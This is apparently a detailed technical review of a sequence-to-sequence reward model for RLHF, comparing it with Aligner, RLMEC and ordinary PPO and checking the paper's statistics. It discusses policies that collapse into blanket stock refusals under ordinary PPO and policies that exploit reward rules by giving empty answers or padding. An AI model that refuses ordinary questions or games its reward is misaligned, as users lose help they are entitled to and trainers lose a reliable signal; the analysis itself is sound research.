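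In the second formula, a correction is also a fresh sample from $\pi_0$, weighted by its chance of beating the input, with no added weight for staying close to the input. In practice, the rewrites should be closer to the original, because half of the training examples are pure copying and because summaries of the same dialogue share names and phrases, which a model can predict better by copying them from the input. Safety data have less of this overlap, since a harmful answer and a warning may share hardly any phrases.

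Some of the corrections may not be improvements. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to declare as few ties as possible when it labelled the summaries. Where two summaries were about equally good, GPT-4 still had to pick one, and correction mapping trained the reward model to replace the other with it.

### Aligner, an earlier correction model

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, had already trained a model to correct responses. Ji, Dai and Yang worked on both projects, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. Aligner is a small model that sits behind another language model. It reads the user's question and the other model's answer, then writes a corrected answer for the user. Its loss is

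$$-\log \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)$$

where $\mu$ is Aligner, $y_o$ the original answer and $y_c$ the corrected one. This has the same form as correction mapping.

Because Aligner needs only the other model's text, it also works with models that developers can reach only through an API. Ji and colleagues tried it on 11 models, with GPT-4 and human annotators comparing the answers before and after correction. When a 7-billion-parameter Aligner corrected GPT-4's answers, the corrected versions won more often than they lost, by 17.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 26.9 for harmlessness. But a second model has to run for every answer.

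Aligner's main training set consists of 50,000 examples built from real edits. Several open models answered 27,000 questions, and then GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised the answers according to written principles, leaving answers that already complied unchanged. Ji and colleagues built the set partly because a single model, Alpaca-7B, had written all the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF.

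That also matters for the seq2seq reward model. If Alpaca-7B wrote all of its safety data too, the reward model learned to correct Alpaca-7B's answers and then had to correct answers from Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B. Their answers may not differ much from Alpaca-7B's, since Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 5,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction data.

Zhou and colleagues' main change from Aligner is to use the correction model during training. Aligner edits a language model's answers after the model has written them and leaves the model unchanged. The seq2seq reward model rewrites the policy's responses during reinforcement learning, and these rewrites determine the reward. After training, the policy answers users on its own. Using ordinary preference pairs instead of written revisions was a smaller change, because Ji and colleagues had also trained versions of Aligner on three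 preference datasets.

The two methods also teach copying differently. Ji and colleagues first trained Aligner to copy original answers, good or bad, and then trained it on corrections. They varied the share of the data used for this warm-up from 2% to 50%. The warm-up improved the final results. They report the best results with at least 10,000 copying examples, but say the right amount is hard to determine.

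This comes closest to testing identity mapping, since Zhou and colleagues don't report a model trained without it. The evidence is indirect because Aligner's warm-up teaches a model how to copy, while identity mapping should also teach it when to copy. Zhou and colleagues weight the two terms equally and don't test other weights.

Aligner's activations suggest that a correction model can learn degrees of editing between copying an answer and starting over. Ji and colleagues found a direction in these activations that corresponds to correcting. By adding or subtracting it at different strengths, they could move the output from copying to heavy rewriting. The amount of editing rose roughly linearly with the strength ($R^2 \approx 0.93$). A seq2seq reward model may learn the same kind of graded editing, though it learns from separately written answers, whereas Aligner's main training set had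 real revisions.

*Stream Aligner* (2025) describes a later version that corrects an answer one sentence at a time, using a loss of the same form. The model copies a sentence if it is correct and rewrites it if it is not. Working on single sentences helps keep corrections close to the original, because each correction has less room to turn into a different answer.

### Whether longer targets teach longer answers

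GPT-4 preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs, so correction mapping trains the model to lengthen summaries more often than to shorten them. Identity mapping halves this effect by adding an equal number of examples in which the length stays the same, but some bias toward longer summaries remains.

The tilt is limited, however, because the reward model imitates its targets instead of maximising a score. Suppose the ideal model from earlier rewrites summaries from a starting model that writes short and long ones equally often. GPT-4 prefers a long summary to a short one 61% of the time and has no preference between two of the same length. Rewriting the summaries once would raise the share of long ones from 50% to 55.5%. Feeding the rewrites back in repeatedly would raise it to 61%, where it would stop. In the earlier example with a scalar reward and a weak KL penalty, the same preference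 favoured the longer summary by billions to one.

This limit applies only to the text the reward model writes. PPO maximises a reward derived from that text, so the policy can still go further than the rewrites. The appendix cases also suggest that the direction of any length bias depends on the data. In the carjacking case, the original has 53 words and the correction has 12.

### How good the rewrites are

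Zhou and colleagues first tested the reward model without any reinforcement learning. They gave it responses from the starting models, counted how many it rewrote and how many it kept, and compared the rewrites with the originals. They conclude that the rewrites fit human preferences better.

This test can reveal rewrites that make a response worse, but it misses bad responses that the reward model copies unchanged, because the comparison covers only the responses it changed. The starting models' responses are also a fairly easy case, because as PPO changes the policy, the reward model has to judge text less and less like its training data.

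If the rewrites are better, developers could use them directly and skip reinforcement learning. A second test compared the starting model's responses, as corrected by the seq2seq reward model, with responses from a policy trained with PPO-T, which is PPO with token-level rewards from the same reward model. The table gives PPO-T's win rate.

| Policy | Safety dialogue | Dialogue summaries | Reddit summaries |
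|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 76.7% | 75.2% | 73.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 82.2% | 78.6% | 79.3% |

The paper reports these win rates with margins of 12 to 19 percentage points, which make them look much less certain than they are. Four of the six margins equal $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the win rate, which is the variance of a single win or loss. If the comparisons are independent, the uncertainty in the win rate would be between one and two points with the 500 or 1,000 test samples listed for each task.

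The result distinguishes how well the reward model trains a policy from how well it writes responses itself. A policy that had only learned to reproduce the rewrites should have roughly tied with them. PPO-T won about three-quarters of the comparisons or more, so by the evaluation's standards, the policy ended up writing better responses than the model that supplied its reward. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the feedback helps the policy generalise beyond simple correction.

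The judging criteria may account for part of the safety result. GPT-4, the main judge, was prompted to choose the response that was less harmful and gave more information about safety, so a short answer like "That is not advisable" would lose to almost any fuller safe answer. A preference for fuller answers can't explain the result on dialogue summaries, where the prompt favoured concise and accurate responses and PPO-T still won at least 75% of the time.

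A more direct test would be to fine-tune the starting model on the corrected responses and compare that policy with PPO-T. Both policies would have learned from the same reward model, one by copying its text and the other through PPO. Zhou and colleagues didn't run this comparison, but Ji and colleagues ran a related one with Alpaca-7B. They fine-tuned it on Aligner's corrections, and separately used the same corrections as the chosen responses in ordinary RLHF.

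Both versions became much safer, with net win rates over the original model of 63.7% for fine-tuning and 62.6% for RLHF. For helpfulness, fine-tuning gained 14.0% while RLHF lost 38.9%. Ji and colleagues attribute the loss to cautious answers with little content, and suggest that information gets lost between the reward model and the policy. This supports the idea that a correction contains useful information that is missing from a scalar reward. With the larger Alpaca2-13B, however, RLHF also raised average helpfulness, by 21.6% compared with 28.4% for fine-tuning.

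Zhou and colleagues also conclude from their win rates that correcting the starting model's responses "cannot surpass RLHF". Their comparison supports this only for PPO-T, because they didn't compare the corrected responses with those of a policy trained by ordinary PPO. Ji and colleagues, however, found that Alpaca-7B with Aligner's corrections beat Alpaca-7B trained with ordinary RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, on all three preference datasets. Correction may therefore be better than ordinary RLHF and worse than PPO-T, but neither group compared all three methods.

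## Turning the rewritten answer into token rewards

PPO needs numerical rewards, but the seq2seq reward model produces text. Zhou and colleagues therefore compare the policy's response with the reward model's rewrite and give each token a score of +1, 0 or -1.

### The scoring rule

The reward model takes the prompt $x$ and the policy's complete response $y$ as input. The rule then goes through the response from the start. At each position $i$, it puts the response's own earlier tokens in place as the beginning of the rewrite and finds the token that the reward model considers most likely to come next:

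$$\hat y_i = \arg\max_{v} P(v \mid x, y, y_{<i})$$

The response appears twice in this formula, once as the text to correct ($y$) and once as the part of the rewrite already in place ($y_{<i}$). Let $j$ be the first position where $\hat y_i$ and $y_i$ differ. The scores are

$$R_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } i < j \\ -1 & \text{if } i \ge j \text{ and } \hat y_i \ne y_i \\ 0 & \text{if } i > j \text{ and } \hat y_i = y_i \end{cases}$$

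So every token earns +1 until the first mismatch. From there on, a mismatch costs a point and a match earns nothing.

The paper illustrates this with the prompt "How can I make bombs?" and a response that begins "Making bombs is unsafe. If you need". It counts "unsafe." as one token.

| Token in the response | Reward model's next token | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Making | +1 |
| bombs | bombs | +1 |
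| is | is | +1 |
| unsafe. | unsafe. | +1 |
| If | You | -1 |
| you | you | 0 |
| need | don't | -1 |

The scores add up to +2. For any response, the sum is the number of tokens before the first mismatch (here 4) minus the total number of mismatches (here 2).

The second "you" in the table is a match, but it follows "If", a word the reward model would not have written. Zhou and colleagues give such matches 0 because making them more likely doesn't help the policy move from a rejected response towards a chosen one. Matches after a mismatch are also weak evidence of quality, since much of a response is easy to predict from its earlier words, whether the answer is good or bad. If these matches earned +1, a harmful answer of 50 tokens with mismatches only at tokens 3, 4 and 5 would score 47 - 3 = 44. Under the actual rule it scores 2 - 3 = -1.

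The formula for positive scores differs between the two versions of the paper. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues give -1 to every token that doesn't qualify for +1, which would include "you". The AAAI version has "-1 until divergence" instead, which can't be meant literally, since there are no mismatches before the first one. Both versions also have a separate formula that gives later matches 0, and the AAAI figure gives "you" a 0, so the rule above follows the figure.

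### One pass is enough

In the paper, the reward model first generates its full rewrite, which shows where the rewrite first differs from the response. It then takes the response as input, token by token, to score the rest. The first step is unnecessary with greedy decoding, where the reward model always picks its most likely token. The rewrite and the response are identical up to the first mismatch, so the reward model makes the same predictions from either one, and the mismatch appears in the same place.

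A language model can predict the next token at every position of a known text in parallel. Developers can therefore feed in the prompt, the response and a second copy of the response in a single forward pass, read off the most likely token at each position of the second copy, and compare. Writing out a 150-token rewrite would take 150 steps, one after another. A scalar reward model also needs one pass, over a text that is shorter by one response. (The shortcut fails if the reward model samples its tokens, because a sampled rewrite can leave the response at a word where the most likely token matched.)

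The reward model therefore never has to write a correction during reinforcement learning. The "language feedback" reaches the policy only as a series of matches and mismatches. In the example, the reward model's ranking of "You" above "If" affects the scores, but whatever it would have written after "You" does not.

The number of mismatches also has a limit. If a token isn't the most likely one, its probability is at most one half, so a response with $m$ mismatches has a probability of at most $2^{-m}$ of coming back unchanged. Rearranged,

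$$m \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(y \mid x, y)}$$

In the ideal case from the previous section, the probability of copying a response equals its win rate against a random rival. A response that beats 20% of its rivals would then have at most two mismatches, and one that beats more than half would have none, so every token would earn +1. An ideal reward model would therefore penalize very few words. A real one, trained on a few thousand prompts, may give even a good response a tiny probability of being copied, and the limit on mismatches would then allow penalties on many harmless words.

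### A list or a sum

PPO can use the scores in two ways. *PPO-T* gives each token its own score as its reward. *PPO-S* adds up the scores and applies the total at the end of the response, where a scalar reward model's score would go. In the example, the total is +2. *RFT-S*, a version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, ranks responses by the same total.

PPO judges a token by all the reward that comes from that point on, compared with the critic's estimate. Leaving out discounting and the KL penalty, the totals for the seven tokens are:

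| | Making | bombs | is | unsafe. | If | you | need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-T | 2 | 1 | 0 | -1 | -2 | -1 | -1 |
| PPO-S | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the critic is untrained and estimates zero everywhere, PPO-S raises the probability of every word, including "If" and "need". PPO-T lowers the probability of "If" the most. It also lowers the probability of "unsafe.", even though that word matched the rewritten answer, because penalties follow it. This side effect fades as the critic learns to predict the rewards that follow each word.

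Zhou and colleagues say the rule "does not optimize irrelevant tokens". This is true of the scores but only roughly true of the training, because "you" has a score of 0 but a total of -1.

PPO-T and PPO-S give any complete response the same total reward, so without discounting they have the same best policy. If one produces better models, the reason must be that its training gets closer to that policy in the time available.

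The seq2seq reward model takes the entire response as input before it scores the first word, so a token's reward can depend on text that comes after it. Normally, the reward would depend only on the token and the text before it. For example, "Making" could receive +1 in a response that ends with a warning and -1 in one that ends with instructions, if the instructions lead the reward model to rewrite the response from the beginning in different words.

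A seq2seq score for one token draws on all the text around it. This partly answers an objection in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025), which argues that a single token often carries too little meaning for an accurate score. That paper instead scores each sentence by how much it changes the reward for the text up to that point. The drawback of seq2seq scores is that the critic has to predict rewards from the text so far, although they depend on words the policy hasn't written yet.

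### Training with half of the rule

Zhou and colleagues trained some models on the safety task with only the negative scores and others with only the positive scores, to test whether the rule needs both.

After training with negative scores alone, Gemma-2B gave an empty response 68.5% of the time and Llama2-7B 86% of the time. The researchers suggest that writing nothing and writing proper tokens both avoid negative scores, but writing nothing is easier.

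Without positive scores, the highest possible total is 0. A response that matches throughout reaches it, but so does an empty one, which needs only an end-of-response token instead of a long run of matching tokens. If each token had a 2% chance of a mismatch, a 50-token response would lose a point on average. The KL penalty is too weak to keep the policy from learning to give empty responses. Suppose the starting model ended its response immediately once in a million times. A policy that always did so would receive a penalty of $0.02 \times \ln(10^6)$, or about 0.28, which is less than the one-point penalty for a single mismatch. Training can also reach the empty response gradually, because each cut in length removes some expected penalties.

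Reinforcement learning researchers knew about this problem before RLHF was applied to language models. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied agents that learn by imitating an expert, with a reward at every step for resembling the expert. An agent does best by ending the episode early if all the rewards are negative, and by prolonging it if they are all positive. In their small example, the expert reaches a goal in two steps and earns about 0.77, while an agent that doubles back once before finishing earns about 1.06.

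Later experiments in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both effects. Agents with only positive rewards kept episodes going until the time limit in every environment. Agents with only negative rewards did well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could end in other ways, their episodes were shorter but they succeeded less often than agents whose rewards could be positive or negative. A language model also has other ways to end an episode, since it can end its response at any point.

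A version called *PPO-T-Pos*, which used only positive scores, trained fairly well. GPT-4 compared its responses with those of the starting models and PPO-T. Each cell gives wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-T-Pos against the starting model | 69% to 21% | 77% to 15% |
| PPO-T against the starting model | 74% to 17% | 83% to 11% |
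| PPO-T against PPO-T-Pos | 56% to 25% | 56% to 26% |

The positive scores alone gave about 85% of the full rule's advantage, measured by wins minus losses against the starting model. However, the samples look small enough that the gap between the first two rows could be chance. The exact figures in the first cell, 69.31% and 20.79%, are 70 and 21 out of 101, and the other percentages are consistent with about 100 comparisons each. The direct comparison is stronger evidence, because a 31-point lead from 100 comparisons has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The negative scores therefore probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

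A policy can learn to avoid mistakes without any penalties because a mismatch ends the run of +1s, which lowers the total reward even when the mismatch itself scores 0. In a 50-token answer that would otherwise match throughout, a mismatch at token 5 reduces the total from 50 to 4. Scoring that mismatch −1 instead of 0 reduces the total by only one more point, to 3.

### Good answers in different words

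The rule treats any departure from the reward model's wording as a fault. In the bomb example, it isn't obvious why starting a sentence with "If" was wrong. The sentence may have been leading to harmful content, or the reward model may just have generated a different opening.

The Ana and Ben summary shows how much the score can depend on wording. Counting words as tokens, "Ben has to work late on Friday, so he and Ana move dinner to Sunday" has 15, and only the last is wrong. If the reward model would have written the same sentence with "Saturday", the summary scores 14 - 1 = 13. But if the reward model would have started with "Dinner", as in "Dinner moves from Friday to Saturday because Ben is working late", then "Ben" is a mismatch, and no later word can get a positive reward. The same summary then scores -2, even if every word between "Ben" and "Sunday" matches.

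A word-by-word comparison of the two sentences would mark nearly every word as an error. The rule avoids this because it restores the response's own words before each comparison, so one difference doesn't affect the comparisons that follow. In the second case, it penalizes only "Ben" and "Sunday". But the thirteen correct words between them go from +1 to 0, which lowers the total reward far more than the two penalties do.

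The rule also ignores how close the tokens' probabilities are. After "he and Ana", the reward model might give "move" a probability of 0.5, "shift" 0.45 and "cancel" 0.001. The policy gets -1 whether it writes "shift" or "cancel".

*TLCR* (2024) argues against fixed token rewards of +1, 0 and -1 for this reason, though it is discussing other methods. To get graded rewards, its researchers gave GPT-4 both responses in a preference pair and told it to improve the rejected one with as few changes as possible. They labelled the words GPT-4 removed as negative, the words it added as positive and the rest as neutral. A classifier trained on these labels estimates the probability $D$ that a token is positive in its context, and the token's reward is $2D - 1$. A token with $D = 0.45$ gets -0.1, and one with $D = 0.001$ gets almost -1.

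Another advantage of a classifier like this over next-token predictions is that it can rate both "move" and "shift" highly, because it judges each word on its own. Next-token probabilities have to add up to 1, so good synonyms split the probability. If five equally good words share all of it evenly, each gets 0.2, and the rule still penalizes four of the five.

### Paying by the token

A fully matching answer receives a total reward of +50 if it has 50 tokens and +10 if it has 10, though the shorter answer may be just as good, or better if the task is to be concise. PPO-T and PPO-S give the same total, so both favor longer answers. RFT-S does too, since it would pick the longest of eight fully matching responses.

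The KL penalty can't do much to limit length either. With $\beta$ at 0.02, one extra point offsets a KL divergence of 50, unless the software rescales the rewards. The reward model limits length instead, because extra words earn points only if they match its rewrite. If it has learned to cut padding, a padded summary stops matching where the padding starts, but if it copies padding, the policy earns a point for each padding word.

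After a mismatch, the incentive reverses to favor stopping, because no later token can earn a reward and each one risks a penalty. An answer that goes wrong at token 5 and has a 10% chance of a mismatch at each later token loses another 4 points on average if it continues for 40 more tokens. Ending there loses at most one point, even if the rule penalizes an end token that the reward model wouldn't have generated.

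Under this rule, the score depends heavily on where a mismatch occurs. A 50-token answer with one mismatch scores 3 if the mismatch is at token 5 and 43 if it is at token 45. A harmless change of wording in the first line therefore lowers the score by 47 points, while a wrong date near the end lowers it by 7.

In safety training, the incentive to write longer answers discourages the blanket refusals that worried Zhou and colleagues. "That is not advisable" has only four words, so it can earn at most about 4 points, while a longer answer that is safe and informative can earn dozens. In summarization, the same incentive encourages the longer summaries they wanted to avoid, although PPO-T's summaries hardly grew in their experiments.

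Dividing the total by the number of tokens would remove the direct reward for length, since every fully matching response would average 1. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024), which trains a different token-level reward model, defines the reward for a whole response as such an average. Under the sequence-to-sequence rule, however, adding predictable words to a bad answer could raise its average. A total of -1 averages -0.2 over 5 tokens but -0.02 over 50.

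### What the corrected words could add

When the policy writes "Sunday" where the reward model would have written "Saturday", the rule marks "Sunday" as wrong but doesn't use "Saturday" to train the policy. Suppose the policy gives "Sunday" a probability of 0.90, "Saturday" 0.02 and all other words together 0.08. If training halves the probability of "Sunday" and the other words keep their proportions, "Saturday" rises to 0.11 and the other wrong words to 0.44. The policy still has to write "Saturday" by chance before it can be rewarded for it. Training on the corrected word would raise its probability directly.

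An earlier method did both. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, introduced RLMEC, which also takes token rewards from a model that rewrites answers. They used it for maths and question answering. Anthropic's Claude 2 served as the teacher, correcting wrong solutions with as few edits as possible, and the reward model learned from those corrections. The reward for a token is

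$$\mathrm{clip}\big(P(y_i \mid x, s, y, y_{<i}) - 0.5,\ a,\ b\big)$$

where $s$ is a reference solution and the clip keeps the value between $a$ and $b$. For wrong answers the range is -0.1 to 0, so only tokens that the reward model finds unlikely have any effect. For right answers it is 0 to 0.5, and only the likely tokens do.

Zhou and colleagues object that RLMEC needs a teacher model to supply corrections. It also needs a reference solution for every problem and a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which are reasonable requirements in maths but not for open-ended chat. The seq2seq reward model needs only ordinary preference pairs. RLMEC's extra requirements do give it cleaner training data. If a correction changes "Sunday" to "Saturday" and nothing else, a model trained on it is unlikely to learn to penalize "Ben".

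RLMEC's rewards are graded, and the seq2seq method could grade its rewards too without extra computation, because the forward pass that finds the most likely token also gives the probability of the token the policy wrote. None of the variants Zhou and colleagues tested uses these probabilities. Graded rewards would soften the penalty for "shift" but wouldn't solve the problem of synonyms, since five equally good words at 0.2 each would all fall below the 0.5 threshold.

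Wording may matter in RLMEC as well. Chen and colleagues tested policies and reward models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each policy did best with the reward model built from the same starting model, even when the other reward model was larger, but the differences were small, between 0.6 and 2.2 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter policy, for example, averaged 62.1% on question answering with the matching reward model and 61.3% with the larger one. Chen and colleagues suggest that models with the same origin produce similar text, which makes the feedback more suitable.

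RLMEC uses token rewards and also trains the policy to imitate the rewritten solution, with extra weight on the words that changed. Chen and colleagues removed each part in turn when training their 13-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Starting model | Both parts | Imitation only | Token rewards only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (common sense) | 76.12 | 79.49 | 77.85 | 74.34 |
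| ARC-Easy (science) | 62.46 | 65.19 | 64.18 | 61.32 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 56.63 | 58.15 | 58.56 | 7.35 |
| MMLU (maths questions) | 41.27 | 45.07 | 43.84 | 20.12 |

Much of the improvement comes from imitating the corrected text, and adding token rewards raises scores by at most 1.6 points. Training on token rewards alone left the model worse than it started on all four tests and ruined its performance on word problems. Chen and colleagues explain that the space of possible answers is too large for a policy to find the right answer from token rewards alone. *TLCR* attributes the failure to an inadequate reward model that has to rely on the imitation term.

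This result raises a concern about PPO-T, which also discards the corrected words, but PPO-T keeps a KL penalty. The RLMEC objective has none, so removing the imitation term also removed the main constraint keeping the policy close to sensible text. Maths problems also usually have one right answer, whereas many different summaries or safe replies are acceptable. PPO-T's models improved on token rewards alone.

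## What the experiments found

The scoring rule rewards length and penalizes harmless changes of wording. Either weakness could have made PPO-T worse than ordinary PPO, but PPO-T did better in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Its summaries kept roughly their original length, its safety answers stayed informative, and GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of every baseline on every task. The margins are too large to be due to chance, but it is less clear how much of them is due to GPT-4's instructions and to a weak version of ordinary PPO.

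### How the comparisons worked

The experiments covered the three tasks described earlier: risky questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, conversations from DialogSum and Reddit posts from TL;DR. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 5,000 examples. Ordinary PPO and PPO-T both started from these fine-tuned models and ran for three epochs with a KL coefficient of 0.02. They used different reward models trained on the same preference pairs.

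The test sets had 1,000 samples for safety, 500 for dialogue summaries and 1,000 for Reddit summaries, along with some held-out prompts from the training data. GPT-4 compared two responses to the same prompt, reasoned about them and chose the better one, with instructions to declare as few ties as possible.

The paper reports a "win-lose ratio", which appears to exclude ties. On the safety task, GPT-4 preferred PPO-T to one of the starting models in 83% of comparisons and preferred the starting model in 11%. Dividing 83 by the two figures' total, 94, gives 0.88, the win rate reported for Gemma-2B.

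Zhou and colleagues ran the evaluation three times to reduce randomness, with the policies generating responses at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0.1 it nearly always picks the most likely one. The three runs would have produced much the same text, so repeating the evaluation adds less than it seems to.

### Summary length

Ordinary PPO made dialogue summaries longer, but PPO-T didn't. The table shows the average length, the change from the starting model, and the win rate against it.

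| Policy | Gemma-2B length | Change | Win rate | Llama2-7B length | Change | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 147.33 | | | 146.69 | | |
| PPO | 162.17 | +14.84 | 0.61 | 164.10 | +17.41 | 0.54 |
| PPO-T | 149.16 | +1.83 | 0.83 | 145.03 | -1.66 | 0.81 |

The paper lists the change for PPO on Llama2-7B as 27.31, but the two lengths beside it differ by 17.41. This looks like a typing error. It overstates the change by more than half but doesn't affect the conclusion.

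The paper also gives no unit for its length figures. If they count tokens, PPO added about a dozen words to each summary, but if they count characters, it added only two or three, which a reader might not notice.

PPO-T's win rate against the starting model is more impressive. Its summaries were within about 1% of the starting model's average length, so they must have been better in some way other than brevity for GPT-4 to prefer them. PPO-S, which adds up the same token scores and gives the policy only the total, also kept the length steady.

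Padding a response raises its score under PPO-T only if the reward model would also have generated the padding, and the steady response lengths suggest that the reward model rarely did. The reward model could still have a length bias, since the policy might have found easier ways to raise its score within three epochs.

### Safety and refusals

For the safety task, Zhou and colleagues measured helpfulness in two ways. The first, utility, is a score from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. That model was trained for Safe RLHF, an earlier project by some of the same researchers. The score's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between policies are meaningful. The second is MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. The numbers in parentheses show the spread of individual utility scores, apparently as a standard deviation.

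| Policy | Utility | MT-Bench | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, starting model | -3.45 (3.20) | 5.59 | |
| Gemma-2B, PPO | -9.57 (0.79) | 5.09 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2B, PPO-T | -4.14 (3.01) | 5.52 | 0.88 |
| Llama2-7B, starting model | -2.65 (3.49) | 5.81 | |
| Llama2-7B, PPO | -12.23 (1.25) | 5.23 | 0.60 |
| Llama2-7B, PPO-T | -4.03 (2.74) | 5.51 | 0.81 |

Ordinary PPO reduced average utility by 6.12 points for Gemma-2B and 9.58 for Llama2-7B, about two to three times the starting model's standard deviation. PPO-T reduced it by only 0.69 and 1.38. Some loss is to be expected when a model stops helping with harmful requests.

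PPO also reduced the standard deviation of Gemma-2B's utility from 3.20 to 0.79, so nearly all of its answers were about equally unhelpful. A policy that gives much the same refusal to every question would produce this pattern. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model learned to do this, but they report no direct count of refusals.

The MT-Bench scores suggest that PPO's collapse into refusals was mostly confined to prompts like those in the safety data, with a modest loss of general ability elsewhere. A caption in the appendix says that PPO "refuses to reply to any questions", but PPO's models scored 5.09 and 5.23 out of 10, and a model that refused every question would have scored close to 1. The paper doesn't include a test on harmless questions that merely sound risky, which would have shown where the refusals stopped.

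#### An example about food poisoning

The appendix compares four answers to "How can I give someone food poisoning?" The starting model explained that contaminated or undercooked food and dirty water can cause food poisoning, then listed the symptoms. The model trained with PPO replied, "No, this statement is offensive and discriminatory in nature, and should not be made." This is harmless, but the user had asked a question and said nothing discriminatory. The reply reads like a stock refusal that the model learned to use everywhere.

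The response from PPO-T's model began, "You cannot give someone food poisoning intentionally." It then described the causes and symptoms, advised rest and plenty of fluids, and suggested seeing a doctor if the symptoms were severe. The response from PPO-S's model was a single sentence claiming that it isn't possible to give someone food poisoning.

PPO-T's answer is clearly more useful than PPO's, but its first sentence is false. Much of the rest repeats what the starting model had written, including the whole sentence about symptoms. PPO-T mainly added a denial that the harmful act is possible and some advice for a person who feels ill. Someone planning to poison a colleague would learn about as much from either answer.

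The starting model's answer has 45 words, PPO's has 14 and PPO-T's has 89. One selected example can't establish a trend, but a reward given for each token would encourage longer answers like PPO-T's. Zhou and colleagues report response lengths only for the dialogue summaries, so it's unclear whether PPO-T's safety answers were generally longer too. If they were, the extra length could have raised both the utility score and the safety win rate, since longer answers have more room for helpful detail.

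### PPO-T against the other training methods

The widest comparison sets PPO-T against ordinary PPO, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). Each cell gives PPO-T's win rate.

| Opponent | Safety, Gemma-2B | Safety, Llama2-7B | DialogSum, Gemma-2B | DialogSum, Llama2-7B | TL;DR, Gemma-2B | TL;DR, Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 87.7% | 75.6% | 80.5% | 77.4% | 67.9% | 72.1% |
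| DPO | 60.5% | 76.2% | 79.5% | 73.4% | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| RFT | 86.8% | 83.2% | 81.2% | 77.9% | 65.9% | 68.7% |

The paper's headline average win rate of 76.9% is the mean of the first row, which compares PPO-T only with ordinary PPO, although the abstract doesn't name the baseline. PPO-T's average win rate is 70.9% against DPO and 77.3% against RFT.

PPO-T's advantage over PPO also varies by task. It averages 82% for safety and 79% for dialogue summaries, where Zhou and colleagues had identified a specific failure in ordinary PPO. It averages 70% for Reddit summaries, where they describe no such failure. The Reddit figure may be a better guide to how the method would perform on a task where a scalar reward works reasonably well.

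The win rates agree with each other fairly well, which is some reassurance about the arithmetic. Under the Bradley-Terry model from earlier, the odds that PPO-T beats PPO should equal PPO-T's odds against the starting model divided by PPO's odds against it. For safety with Gemma-2B, this gives

$$\frac{0.88/0.12}{0.59/0.41} \approx \frac{7.33}{1.44} \approx 5.1$$

or a win rate of about 84%, compared with the 87.7% that GPT-4's direct comparisons gave. The same calculation for the other safety result and the two dialogue results comes within five points of the reported figures.

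The paper doesn't compare DPO with ordinary PPO, but their results against PPO-T can be used to estimate how they would compare. For safety with Gemma-2B, PPO-T beats PPO 87.7% of the time and DPO 60.5% of the time, which implies that DPO would beat PPO about 82% of the time. In the other five columns, DPO and PPO are almost level, with DPO's implied win rate between 49% and 55%.

So the highest number in the table, 87.7%, probably reflects an unusually poor PPO run as well as a good PPO-T run. DPO seems to have avoided much of the damage on that task without rewrites or token rewards. Whether it also avoided the collapse into refusals is unclear, because Zhou and colleagues give utility scores only for the starting models and the PPO variants. They don't report summary lengths for DPO or RFT either.

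### Prompts the reward model hadn't seen

To test the reward models on unfamiliar text, Zhou and colleagues trained both kinds on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then ran PPO on prompts from XSum, a collection of news articles. GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries.

| Comparison | Gemma-2B | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO against the starting model | 56.7% | 61.6% |
| PPO-T against the starting model | 75.2% | 74.2% |
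| PPO-T against PPO | 71.9% | 68.3% |

The seq2seq reward model still improved the policy on news articles, and by more than the scalar reward model did. This suggests that the seq2seq model had learned something about good summaries that applies beyond Reddit posts.

The results on news articles are weaker evidence that the seq2seq reward model handles unfamiliar prompts better. Averaged across the two language models, PPO-T beat PPO 70.0% of the time on Reddit posts and 70.1% on news articles. If the scalar reward model's performance had dropped more with the change of material, PPO-T's lead should have grown. Measuring that drop directly would also require PPO's win rate over the starting model on Reddit posts, which the paper doesn't give.

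The shift is also mild. Both datasets involve short English summaries of a single text, and the policies had the news prompts during reinforcement learning, so only the reward models were used outside their training data. A harder test would move between tasks, for example from summarizing to answering questions.

### How certain the win rates are

The paper reports a wide margin with nearly every win rate. For example, it gives PPO-T's win rate against PPO on Reddit summaries as 67.9% ± 21.8%. If the margin is an error bar, PPO-T might not be better than PPO.

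But as in the comparison between PPO-T and the reward model's own rewrites, most of these margins are the variance of a single win or loss rather than error bars. That variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the win rate. For 67.9%, it is $0.679 \times 0.321 = 0.218$, which is the printed margin.

The four tables above contain 32 win rates for PPO and PPO-T. For 28 of them, the paper's margin equals $p(1-p)$, apart from rounding, where $p$ is the win rate. One of the other four margins is 28.4%, which can't be a variance of this kind because $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 25%.

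An error bar should shrink as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. The standard error of a win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

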